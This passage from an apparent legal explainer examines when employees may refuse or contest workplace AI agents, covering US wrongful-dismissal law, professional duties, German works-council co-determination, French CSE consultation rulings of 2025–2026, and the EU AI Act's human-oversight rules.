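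Texas has one of the narrowest versions. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said he had been dismissed for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water. The Texas Supreme Court allowed his claim but limited such claims to employees dismissed solely for refusing to commit an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. A Texas employer that had also marked the clerk down for low AI use could argue that her refusal was not the sole reason for her dismissal.

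California accepts policies found in its constitution, statutes and some regulations, but they must benefit the public. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), an employee had warned his company that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The state's supreme court held that the warning served only the company's private interest. A clerk who refuses to use an agent because it overpays suppliers would probably lose for the same reason, since only her employer is harmed.

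New York's highest court rejected the exception altogether in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), a case brought by an assistant treasurer who said he was dismissed for reporting accounting fraud. Since 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe is illegal. A New York employee who is reasonably mistaken about the law can therefore still win, whereas a Texas employee has to show that the act was a crime.

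Suppose the clerk's agent backdates invoices to move costs into an earlier quarter and prompts her to confirm the entries. Federal securities law forbids knowingly falsifying a listed company's books, and a willful violation is a crime. If she reports the false dates and her manager tells her to confirm them anyway, she has good legal prospects if she refuses, even in Texas. Her position is weaker if she refuses to use the agent at all. The employer will say that it ordered her to use accounting software, that software makes mistakes, and that her job is to correct them.

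In *Morrish v Henlys (Folkestone) Ltd* (1973), a similar British case that did not involve AI, a driver was dismissed for refusing to accept his manager's false entries in the record of diesel he had drawn. The court found the dismissal unfair because an employee does not have to go along with falsified records.

Workers may find it hard to judge whether a disclosure of confidential data is illegal. A hospital billing clerk may see that an agent sends patients' records to an outside vendor and assume that this breaks the law. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a vendor may receive such records to work for the hospital if it has signed a contract with the required safeguards, and the clerk has probably never seen the contract. If she asks and learns that none exists, she can point to a specific violation. In New York, a reasonable belief that the disclosure is illegal may be enough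 to protect her even if a valid contract later turns up. The case is simpler if the agent emails one patient's file to another patient and she refuses to let it continue unsupervised, though whether she has refused an illegal act would still depend on what her manager told her to do.

### When a professional must override the tool

Licensed professionals answer to a regulator as well as to an employer. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require a junior lawyer to follow the professional rules even when a supervisor orders otherwise, but she may rely on the supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question about her duties. Under the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs. An associate told to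 let an agent that learns from its inputs read client email without consent should refuse. If a partner has checked the contract and reasonably concluded that the vendor cannot train on the data, the associate can usually go ahead.

Accountants have a comparable duty under the code of the American Institute of CPAs, which forbids members to subordinate their judgment to a supervisor's when the result would be a material misstatement. A member who cannot resolve the disagreement must take it to higher management and, if that fails, consider whether to stay in the job. The duty applies whether an AI agent or a colleague introduced the error.

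A professional duty to refuse does not automatically protect the person's job. New York made an exception to its strict rule in *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), where a law firm had dismissed an associate who insisted that it report a colleague's misconduct, as the professional rules required. A New Jersey doctor lost in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980). She had stopped work on a drug containing saccharin because she thought testing it on patients was unethical. The court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, but it found that she was relying on her own view of a disputed medical question. A professional who refuses to use AI would likewise have a stronger case if they could cite a rule that the particular use would break than if they only thought AI was generally unreliable.

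A nurse can more easily defend overriding a recommendation than refusing to use the system that produces it. Suppose a hospital's software flags a patient as septic and recommends a large volume of fluid, but the nurse knows the patient has heart failure. She is expected to use her judgment, call the doctor and record why she did not follow the alert. If she refuses to look at the alerts at all, and the hospital has no other way of watching for sepsis, she may be neglecting the patient.

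Texas has a narrow public-policy exception but protects nurses unusually well. A nurse there may refuse to do anything that would be grounds for reporting her to the state nursing board, provided she gives that reason when she refuses, and her employer may not retaliate. She can also invoke "safe harbor", a procedure in which she asks a peer review committee to decide whether an assignment would violate her duty to the patient.

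Recent state laws on clinical AI mostly do not address whether workers may refuse to use it. An Oregon law passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026 forbids an AI agent to use a title such as "registered nurse". Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about it. In August 2025, Illinois forbade licensed therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, so a therapist ordered to do so can cite an explicit prohibition. None of these laws expressly gives a hospital nurse the right to override a tool her employer requires, and nurses' unions have sought that right in their contracts instead.

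## Consent rights of works councils in Germany and similar systems

A German employer usually needs the works council's consent before it can make staff use an AI agent. The main reason is section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*), a surveillance rule from 1972 that gives the council a co-determination right over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The council may therefore be able to delay the agent even if an accounts clerk told to use it has no religious objection, disability or unlawful order to rely on.

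### Why almost any agent counts as a monitoring device

Even simple software counts as a technical device. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, held that an employer needed the works council's consent to record attendance in Excel.

A device counts as "designed to" monitor employees if it is objectively capable of monitoring them, a position that Hornung and Lurtz (2018) describe as settled since 1975. In that year the Federal Labour Court rejected the natural reading of the words, which would exempt a tool that the employer bought to pay invoices. Haufe, a German legal publisher, explains that the employer's intention is irrelevant because the right protects employees' control over their personal data. There is also a practical reason to ignore intention, because employees cannot see what a manager intends, and a manager with no interest in an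 employee's log this year may want it next year, when it already holds twelve months of her work.

Germany's Federal Labour Court interpreted works councils' consent rights quite broadly in a 2016 case about a blood donation service's Facebook page, where visitors could post comments about the staff who had treated them. The court held that the employer needed the works council's consent for that function, even though the comments came from members of the public.

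No. 6 applies more clearly to an agent that pays invoices under the clerk's login, because its log may record when she started it, how many payments she approved, how long she took over each one and how often she overrode it. Keßenich, in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, expects no. 6 to cover almost every AI system that an employer introduces. An agent might fall outside no. 6 if its logs couldn't be traced to an individual, but few finance departments would accept untraceable payments.

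In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court found that one arrangement fell outside the works council's consent rights. The employer had let staff choose to use ChatGPT in a web browser through their private accounts, and had issued guidelines and a manual. The group works council, which represents employees across several companies under common control, applied for a preliminary injunction, but the court refused it. The employer could not see the data that the chatbot's operator collected, and a works agreement already covered whatever the browser recorded. The employer had also asked staff to identify AI-generated results, but the court held that this information came from the employees and not from the tool.

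Most of the facts that helped this employer no longer apply when workers are required to use an agent. Use is not voluntary, the company owns the accounts, and the agent runs on company systems. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) notes that an employer that installs AI programs on its own devices can see who uses them, when and how often, which triggers the co-determination right. Keßenich welcomes the ruling but advises employers to allow only company accounts, because private ones may leak confidential data. An employer that follows this advice will normally need the council's consent. The ruling is also only an interim decision by a court of first instance.

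### Conduct, health and performance ratings

Two other items in section 87(1) may apply. No. 1 covers order in the workplace and employees' conduct, which the courts distinguish from instructions about how to do the work. The Hamburg court treated the ChatGPT guidelines as instructions about work and found no right under no. 1. But Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, rates the legal risk under no. 1 as high where an employer sets clear rules on using AI tools. Much depends on what the rules say. A usage policy can easily contain both instructions about work, such as "Use the agent for all supplier invoices", and provisions that look more like rules of conduct, such as a duty to report colleagues who misuse the agent.

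No. 7 covers health protection. The Hamburg court rejected this ground because it saw no proof that using AI at work endangered employees' health, which is unsurprising for an optional chatbot. A council representing workers who must approve 300 payments an hour has a stronger case. But the Federal Labour Court held in 2017 that a council can insist on specific protective measures only where a hazard has been established, normally through the employer's risk assessment. The council also has a say in how the employer carries out that assessment, so it can first demand that the assessment cover workload and mental strain, then bargain over limits once the results are in. The council may have a claim even where the stress would not entitle the clerk to stop work.

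Section 94(2) requires the works council's consent to general principles for assessing employees. Covington applies it to assessment by AI, but it also seems to cover a rule that marks staff down for using too little AI, as measured by log-ins or tokens. Section 95 gives the council co-determination over guidelines for selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, and since 2021 it has expressly applied where AI helps to draw up those guidelines. According to Covington, a tool that filters employees for redundancy could fall under section 95, while a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot typically would not.

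If the agent fundamentally changes working methods, sections 111 and 112 may require the employer to negotiate over the whole change. The council can enforce a social plan, which compensates employees for their losses, but it cannot force the employer to abandon or redesign the change.

### Information and a paid expert

Section 90(1) no. 3 requires the employer to inform the council in good time about planned working procedures, including the use of AI. The employer must then discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. Under section 80(2), the council can also demand the documents it needs throughout the project. The EU AI Act separately requires notice for high-risk AI systems. None of these rights lets the council block an AI agent, but the information can help it determine whether it has other grounds to do so.

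Documents are of limited use to a works council that cannot interpret them. Brenscheidt (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for heads of human resources, that employers hold detailed vendor documentation while councils often receive only high-level descriptions. Even the employer may not fully understand how a proprietary tool reaches a decision.

Section 80(3) lets the works council call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Since a 2021 amendment, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Orrick suggests that the council can call in an expert only if the company lacks the expertise itself, but that restriction belongs to the general rule. The two sides must still agree on the person, the subject and the fee, and if they cannot, a labour court decides. This can delay the council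 by several weeks, and the employer too if it cannot launch the agent without the council's consent.

### From negotiation to an injunction

If the clerk's company wants to introduce the payment agent at all eight of its offices, the central works council may negotiate instead of her local council. Section 50 (in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation) gives the central council authority over matters that affect several establishments and that the local councils cannot settle themselves. The Federal Labour Court applied this rule to Microsoft Office 365 in 2022, because the employer in that case could administer the software and monitor its users from one place. The central council's authority also covers establishments without their own council, so clerks there can benefit from the agreement too.

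The company and the central council negotiate. If they cannot agree, either side can call in a conciliation committee. If they also disagree on its neutral chair or the number of members, a labour court decides. The chair first tries to broker a deal. If that fails, the other members vote, and the chair joins a second vote only if the first produces no majority. The committee must weigh the company's interests against the employees', and its decision has the same effect as a works agreement. Either side then has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its discretion. The employer pays for the committee.

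Brenscheidt calls co-determination "a veto right". It feels much like one to a project manager, but the conciliation committee can overrule the council. The council can still cause delay, which gives it a good deal of bargaining power while the employer waits. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) says that negotiations over IT systems typically take months.

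If the company switches the agent on regardless, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction. The Federal Labour Court rejected a general right to such injunctions in 1983, leaving councils with a remedy only against gross breaches, but it reversed itself in 1994. Covington says that a court may halt a rollout or suspend a system already in use until the employer has completed the procedure. An employer that ignores the order faces fines of up to €10,000 for each breach, which may not deter a large company. A council elected after the agent was introduced can also assert its rights over the agent's continued use.

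Works councils can lose the right to an injunction by refusing to take part in negotiations. In 2019 the Federal Labour Court refused an injunction against a hospital's duty rosters because the works council had rejected the rosters, declined to negotiate and obstructed the conciliation committee. A council that wants to delay the introduction of an AI agent therefore has to negotiate and bring points to discuss.

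### When an employee may decline the instruction

An individual employee may also have a right of her own when the employer lacks the works council's required consent. German courts treat a measure that burdens individual employees as invalid without that consent. The Great Senate of the Federal Labour Court, which resolves fundamental questions for the court's separate divisions, confirmed this in 1991. Employers had offset a collectively agreed pay rise against the extra pay they gave above the union rate. The offset was invalid where it changed how the extra pay was distributed and the employer had bypassed the council, and employees could claim the money.

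By the same reasoning, the clerk need not follow an order to work with an agent that the employer introduced in breach of no. 6. Covington is more cautious, saying that such measures "may be considered legally ineffective" until the council consents or the committee decides. It gives the example of a court finding that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the AI system.

The clerk can probably refuse the instruction without first getting a court to set it aside. One division of the Federal Labour Court used to hold that employees had to follow an unfair instruction until a court set it aside, but it gave up that view in 2017, in a case about a man who had refused a transfer from Dortmund to Berlin. That case concerned fairness, not co-determination, but it would be odd if an instruction that lacked the council's consent were more binding than an unfair one.

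An employee can refuse to use an AI agent for lack of works council consent only if several conditions are met, and she may not know whether they are. Her workplace must have a council or come under a central one. Only about a third of private-sector employees have a works council, according to figures from the German Economic Institute in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. The agent must also fall under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, and the council must not have agreed to it already, perhaps in a framework agreement on IT that she has never read. If the employer only failed to inform the council under section 90, the order to use the agent still binds her, because that section does not require consent.

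The clerk could lose her job if she is wrong on any of these points. If a court later finds that an agreement from 2019 covered the agent, she refused a valid instruction. Her employer could give her a formal warning for that and dismiss her if she kept refusing. Before refusing, she would be wise to ask the council in writing whether it has consented, and to offer to pay the invoices by hand. An employer that turns down work she is willing and entitled to do generally still owes her wages.

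A clerk's right to decline to use the agent ends when the works council consents or the conciliation committee rules. Even without that consent, the employer may still be able to use the agent's logs against her. In 2007 the Federal Labour Court held that a breach of co-determination does not by itself prevent an employer from using evidence in a dismissal case. If the logs show that she sent a payment to her own account, the lack of consent is unlikely to protect her from dismissal.

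### What AI works agreements contain

Employers and works councils often disagree about which terms a council can insist on in an agreement. The Hesse Regional Labour Court limited a council's demands in a December 2024 decision on "HCM – People Engine", a system for managing personnel data. A conciliation committee had imposed a works agreement that described the software's functions and set out when the employer could use log data to monitor performance and behaviour. The council challenged the agreement because it lacked comprehensive data protection rules, and objected in particular to the processing of employee data in the United States.

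The court upheld the agreement. As Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025) explains, a conciliation committee can decide only matters on which the council has an enforceable right. Section 87 grants that right only where legislation has not already settled the matter, and the court held that data protection law had settled it. The two sides may voluntarily agree more specific rules on data processing in a works agreement, but the council cannot force the employer to accept them.

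The council keeps much of its say after this ruling, but GÖRG, which advises employers, goes too far in calling worries about employees' rights "completely unfounded". GÖRG's own list of typical subjects for an IT agreement includes the system's purposes, access and administrator rights, interfaces with other systems, and any monitoring of conduct or performance. A council can still insist on limits to who reads the clerk's logs, because reading them is monitoring. But if the agent sends images of her screen to a vendor abroad, the council may have no enforceable say over where the vendor stores them or when it deletes them. Simmons & Simmons says that other regional courts may not follow the one in Hesse.

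The court's reasoning also affects agents that make mistakes, because no. 6 concerns monitoring and does not obviously let a council dictate an acceptable error rate or a maximum payment. A committee that imposed a payment limit under no. 6 merely to protect the company's money would probably exceed its powers. The employer can agree to such a limit voluntarily, and it has a reason to do so when it needs the council's signature on the monitoring rules. A concession obtained in those negotiations may therefore be the council's best safeguard against an agent's mistakes.

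Agreements made specifically for AI tend to go beyond GÖRG's list. Brenscheidt recommends one master agreement with an annex for each system, organised by what the AI does, such as supporting decisions or profiling people, because companies may replace a named product within 18 months. He advises employers to state how long they keep performance data, who may see it and which conclusions about individuals they may not draw from it. He thinks it is unworkable to promise that a human will review every decision, and suggests naming the decisions that need a person, including dismissals and performance ratings. For the payment agent, a similar clause might require the clerk to approve every change to a supplier's bank details.

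The city of Stuttgart's staff council, the public-sector counterpart of a works council, obtained a broader commitment. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper by the regional trade union confederation DGB Baden-Württemberg, the city must evaluate AI applications before it uses them, asking whether co-determination can still control them at all and how they affect the intensity of work. The first question is unusual, and useful for agents, because it allows for the possibility that co-determination can't control an application. Employees and their representatives also have a right to training.

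### Whether an update reopens the agreement

Vendors change agents much faster than councils renegotiate agreements. No. 6 covers a device's use as well as its introduction, so an update that adds a new way to monitor staff needs fresh consent unless the existing agreement provides for it. In November 2026 the Austrian trade union federation, ÖGB (2026), objected to "Smart Reports", a new function from the AI company Anthropic. The function lets companies analyse how their staff use AI, including which uses the function classes as inefficient or private. Under certain settings, the results can be linked to individual employees. A German employer whose works council had already consented to Anthropic's software would struggle to argue that the old agreement covered this function without mentioning it.

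An employer may also replace the model without changing the interface. The new model may misread invoices that the old one handled correctly, yet log exactly the same data. No. 6 then probably gives the council no new right, even though the change could affect the clerk more than an extra usage report would. The council may have to rely on its right to information, or on health protection if the new model increases her workload.

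A well-drafted agreement can fill this gap. Brenscheidt proposes that material changes should lead to renegotiation, while smaller ones require only notice and a fixed review period. An employer will want "material" to cover only new monitoring functions. A council concerned about reliability should ask for the definition to also cover replacement of the underlying model and any increase in what the agent may do without approval.

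### The coalition's plan to speed things up

The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wants to shorten the procedure. Point 20 of the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), the reform programme the federal government published in July, promises that companies will be able to introduce software and updates more simply and quickly. It says this must happen in line with the works council's co-determination rights but does not say how. The coalition asked employers and unions to propose rules by mid-October, possibly including changes to the Works Constitution Act. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) describes relief for companies with large AI projects as possible but leaves open whether the talks will produce substantial reform.

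In September, the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) called for deadlines and for employers to be allowed to decide provisionally in especially urgent cases, without the works council's consent or a ruling from the conciliation committee, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The BDA's president, Rainer Dulger, argued that companies lose orders and competitiveness when digital projects are delayed, which ultimately puts jobs at risk. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, rejected the proposals the next day and said that co-determination should be extended, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*. André Arenz, the union's board member for co-determination, said that companies with co-determination performed better and that works councils protected employees' health.

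The employers have a point about updates, since a company that is unsure whether a security patch changes the agent's monitoring functions may delay the patch to avoid a dispute. An update clause or a statutory exemption for changes that add no monitoring would solve this problem. The proposed power to act alone goes much further than the problem requires. By the time a committee ruled on the payment agent, the company might have cancelled the old system and retrained its staff, so rejecting the agent would cause considerable disruption. Unless the law defined "urgent" narrowly, the council would lose most of its bargaining power, even though it kept its formal right.

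By December 2026, the employers' confederation BDA and the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) had reached a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The government therefore has no joint proposal on co-determination and must decide whether to legislate without one.

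### Austria, the Netherlands and Italy

Austrian councils have a stronger right over a narrower range of systems. According to ÖGB, an employer with a works council needs a works agreement for a control measure that touches on human dignity, such as video surveillance, GPS tracking or work equipment that records performance. The council can veto such a measure, because no conciliation body can replace its consent. The mere possibility of monitoring is not enough to trigger this right, and the parties may disagree about whether an agent's log is intrusive enough to affect anyone's dignity. For some less intrusive systems that process personnel data, a conciliation board can override the council's refusal. In a workplace without a council, the employer needs each employee's consent to a measure that touches on human dignity. An Austrian clerk without a council may therefore be able to refuse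 such monitoring herself, whereas section 87 gives a German clerk in the same position no such right.

Dutch law is closer to the German test. Article 27 of the Works Councils Act requires the council's consent to arrangements for handling employees' personal data and to systems suitable for monitoring their attendance, behaviour or performance. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a court for permission, which the judge may grant if the refusal is unreasonable or if weighty business, economic or social reasons require the decision. An employer that introduces an AI agent without the required consent or permission risks having the decision declared void, but only if the council objects in writing within a month of learning about it.

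In Italy, employers must usually deal with workplace union representatives. Article 4 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 allows equipment that makes remote monitoring of workers possible only if it serves organisational or production needs, workplace safety or the protection of company property. The employer also needs the representatives' agreement or, failing that, authorisation from the labour inspectorate. A 2015 reform exempted tools that employees use to do their work. An employer could plausibly argue that this exemption covers a payment agent's function of paying invoices, but the argument is weaker for a function that reports to a manager how long a clerk took to approve them.

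## Consultation rights in France and under European Union law

French works councils have a right to be consulted about new technology, but they lack the co-determination right that German works councils have. Before a French company starts using an AI agent to pay invoices, for example, it must wait for the opinion of its works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE). It can then use the agent even if the CSE advises against it. Since February 2025, French judges have repeatedly stopped companies from using AI tools until the CSE has given its opinion.

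### How a French consultation works

Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code gives the social and economic committee (CSE) the right to be consulted in companies with at least 50 employees. Point 4 of the article's list covers "the introduction of new technologies" and any major change to health, safety or working conditions. A CSE can rely on either ground, but the first is usually easier to prove because the article does not require the new technology to be a major change.

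The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé* (2025), issued in a dispute at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, summarises the case law on when an employer must consult. The employer must do so before management commits the company to a sufficiently definite plan, even if the practical details are still open, and before each decision if the project involves a series of them. The accounts clerk's company should therefore consult before it commits itself to the payment agent, and perhaps again before it lets the agent pay without her approval.

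The consultation period starts when the employer gives the CSE information about the project. Unless a company agreement sets other limits, the CSE has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The limit is three months if experts assist both a central CSE and the CSEs of individual establishments. If the CSE gives no opinion by the deadline, its opinion is treated as negative, so it cannot hold up a project by declining to vote. When the CSE appoints an expert on new technology, the employer normally pays 80% of the fee and the CSE pays the rest from its budget. The employer can challenge the appointment in court.

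A CSE that lacks information can ask a court to order the missing documents. Applying does not automatically extend the consultation deadline, but the judge can extend it if the CSE applied in time and had particular difficulty getting the information it needed. At France Télévisions, the central CSE wanted to know the tools' limits, how autonomous they were, how the supplier would update them, and what the company had done to ensure reliable answers and human control. The judge refused to order the documents because the consultation had not yet begun. A council worried about a payment agent's mistakes would need much the same information as the CSE requested.

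The employer must explain how it has responded to the CSE's opinion, and it may then go ahead. An employer that skips the consultation can face a criminal fine of €7,500 for obstructing the CSE. For most companies, the greater risk is that an interim judge (*juge des référés*) can suspend the project within months if the breach is clear.

### The suspensions of 2025

The first AI case came from Nanterre, near Paris. In January 2024, a company told its CSE that it planned to introduce applications that used AI, but argued that it did not have to consult the CSE about them. The CSE sued in June. Management opened a consultation in September, and the CSE returned to court in November because the company had already put the applications into use. The company replied that it was still testing them.

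On 14 February 2025, the judge suspended the applications until the consultation ended. According to the law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, the judge held that the pilot was "a first implementation" of the project, not merely an experiment needed to prepare it. The pilot had run for several months, and all the employees concerned were using the tools at least in part. Had the judge ruled otherwise, an employer could have avoided consultation for as long as it called the project a pilot.

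The CSE at a trade press company asked management to negotiate a framework for using AI, but management repeatedly refused. The company's tools improved the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. On 15 July 2025, a judge in Créteil suspended the tools until the CSE had completed its consultation, but allowed the company's working groups on AI to continue. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first ruling to state expressly that deploying an AI tool counts as introducing new technology under Article L. 2312-8. The judge also found that the tools were likely to affect journalists' working conditions.

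The France Télévisions order of 2 September 2025 reached opposite results for two tools. MedIAGen was a secure platform that gave staff access to commercial generative AI and let them build assistants for particular tasks. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. Raiponse, a chatbot, had answered human resources questions since 2022. The company had consulted the central CSE about the first version, but not about the second, which it launched in March 2025.

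France Télévisions argued that MedIAGen only gave employees safer access to tools they already used, and that using it was optional. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris held that the company still had to consult. Before 2018, the Labour Code required consultation only on "important" projects to introduce new technology. The current text drops that condition, so it was enough that the technology was likely to affect workers. The court mentioned possible losses of autonomy, initiative and reflection, as well as more intense work. In its own documents, the company described MedIAGen as a way to improve efficiency, and it required training before anyone could use the platform.

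The judge ordered France Télévisions to open a consultation within 15 days of receiving the order and to suspend the rollout until the consultation was complete. Each obligation carried a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. The CSE had asked for €5,000 a day and €10,000 in provisional damages. The judge refused the damages because the company had a serious argument that it did not need to consult.

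The social and economic committee (CSE) lost its claim over the second version of the chatbot, which replaced an older language-processing system with a large language model, covered more subjects and could write longer, more personal answers. Staff representatives feared that a wrong answer might lead an employee to give up a right. The judge replied that errors were already a problem in the old version, which answered correctly only about 85% of the time, and that the CSE had not shown a change in technology or new functions likely to affect workers.

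This part of the order is less convincing, because a system that composes its own answers can make different mistakes from one that selects them, even if both are right 85% of the time. The ruling may still help an employer whose vendor replaces the model behind a payment agent. If the agent's functions stay the same, the employer will argue that the CSE has already given its opinion.

### The rulings of 2026

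On 29 January 2026, a Nanterre judge took a broader view of software replacement. A company's licence had expired for a program that staff used to record their skills and generate CVs. Management wanted to replace it with two new programs, and informed the central CSE without consulting it. Management pointed out that the old program already contained AI and that employees could choose whether to use the new ones. The judge accepted that the new functions did not go substantially beyond the old ones, but still required a consultation.

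According to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*, two changes decided the case. The new programs were for the whole company, whereas only two business units had used the old one, and the company would use data from the new programs in annual reviews and other personnel processes. CMS calls some of the reasoning in these cases legally debatable, and it is odd to describe software as new technology after finding that it does much the same as its predecessor. Still, an employee has more reason to care whether a program affects her annual review than whether its code is new.

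Less than two weeks later, on 10 February, a Paris judge ruled for an employer. The company was offering Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant to volunteers in a four-month trial. Its CSE tried to bring about a consultation by appointing an expert, arguing that Copilot was a major change to health, safety or working conditions. The judge rejected that argument because the trial was short and voluntary, the company had not yet decided on a full rollout, and the CSE had not identified a definite effect on employees' work or health. Copilot was not meant for specific tasks or posts, and higher productivity was not in itself a health risk.

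CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* argues that the CSE would also have lost if it had relied on the introduction of new technology, because any effect on workers was hypothetical. That is uncertain, because in the MedIAGen case the same court required consultation even though use of the tool was voluntary and its exact effects on employees were unknown. The February ruling is therefore good authority for running a short voluntary trial without consultation, but weaker authority for treating every general-purpose assistant as exempt.

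On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal suspended a specialist media company's AI tools until the company had completed consultation with its works council (CSE). The company had issued an IT policy on tools such as ChatGPT and put its own editorial assistant on the intranet. The assistant transcribed recordings, corrected or rephrased texts and suggested headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that the court read "new technologies" broadly to include any technology new to the company, even if it was common elsewhere and some employees had already used AI on their own initiative. The court also expected the assistant to have a significant effect on working conditions and on the nature and volume of employees' tasks.

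This was probably the appeal from Créteil, though Flichy Grangé does not name the lower court. Both cases involved a specialist press company and tools for transcribing recordings and improving texts, the appeal's case number dates from 2025, and Créteil is in the Paris court's district. The appeal ruling carries more weight than the earlier interim orders, but none of these decisions comes from the Court of Cassation, which has the final say on interpreting the Labour Code.

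### What decides whether the employer must consult

The effect on people's work seems to matter most. The press tools took over part of a journalist's job, and the Nanterre skills software fed into annual reviews, but the judge in the Copilot case saw no link to any particular task. Duration matters too, mainly because a short trial leaves the final decision open. A four-month limit helped the employer in the Copilot case, while the pilot in the first Nanterre case was already working like a rollout.

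The CSE has a stronger case when employees must use a tool, but it can also win when use is voluntary. France Télévisions and the company with the skills software both said that employees were free not to use the tools, and both lost. In the Copilot case, it helped the employer that the trial was voluntary, short and limited in its effects.

An order that every accounts clerk must use the payment agent from now on would fail on all these points, because it is compulsory and permanent and changes a specific task. The company would find it very hard to show that it could skip the consultation.

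The company could begin with a short trial for volunteers. CMS notes that some recent collective agreements require the employer to inform the CSE before a test, and suggests that a CSE is then less likely to demand a full consultation while the test continues. A trial could also help the CSE give a better opinion, because after four months it could ask how many invoices the agent had paid to the wrong supplier, whereas before the trial it might have only the vendor's sales material. But if the company dismantles the old payment system during those four months, little will be left to discuss when the CSE is consulted.

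CSEs brought the claims that led to the French orders, and none of the orders established that an individual employee could refuse a tool because the employer had bypassed the CSE. German law gives the clerk a better argument for refusing on that ground. In France, her safest course is to ask her CSE representatives whether the company has consulted them, and to let them go to court if it has not. After the consultation, a negative opinion from the CSE does not entitle her to refuse the tool.

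### The EU's general consultation directive

Directive 2002/14 sets a minimum standard for informing and consulting employees across the EU. Each member state applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. Under Article 4, the employer must consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how the company organises work. The representatives must receive information in time to prepare, be able to meet management, and get a reasoned response to their opinion. The two sides must consult "with a view to reaching an agreement", but the directive does not require them to reach one.

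The word "substantial" makes this right narrower than the French one. It probably covers an agent that takes over a whole department's invoice payments, but not a chatbot that a few clerks use to draft emails. A French CSE might still be able to treat the chatbot as new technology.

Article 8 requires member states to provide adequate procedures for enforcing these rights and to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties. It lets them decide whether a court can stop the employer's project. French judges treat suspension as an appropriate remedy, and the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris relied on Article 8 and a 2024 Court of Cassation ruling when it suspended MedIAGen.

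Britain implemented the same directive while it was an EU member and has kept the rules, but its enforcement is much weaker. Employees usually have to request a consultation arrangement, and the request needs the support of at least 2% of the workforce and at least 15 people. An employer that then fails to consult faces a penalty of up to £75,000, but the Central Arbitration Committee, which hears these complaints, cannot suspend the employer's decision. A large British company could therefore treat the penalty as a cost of introducing an AI agent on schedule.

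### Notice and human oversight under the AI Act

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. This duty applies only to high-risk systems and does not replace consultation under national law. The Act expressly lets member states give workers stronger protection.

High-risk systems include those meant for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance. Some systems that do not significantly influence decisions are exempt. An agent that only pays invoices is not on the list, even if it makes payment errors. If the employer adapts it to score a clerk on how quickly she approves payments, that use may well be high-risk. The employer may then have to take on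 the much heavier duties of a provider, the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Depending on the circumstances, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

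The overseer's authority is the closest thing in the AI Act to a right to refuse. If a personnel department uses an agent to rank employees for redundancy, the agent's overseer must be able to reject the ranking. But the employer chooses the overseer, and the Act doesn't give the ranked employees the power to switch the agent off. The Act also has no specific rule against punishing an overseer who stops a system more often than a manager wants. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this may not protect an overseer who stopped a system without reporting a breach.

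These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and a guide by the French union federation Solidaires still gives that month as the deadline. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the workplace systems described above. Until then, workers who want information about such a system must rely on national consultation law, data protection law or an agreement with their employer.

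According to Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the Omnibus also removed machinery and its AI safety components from the rules that apply directly under the AI Act. The Commission has until August 2028 to write corresponding safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. One example in the paper is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

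### Stronger rules for platform workers

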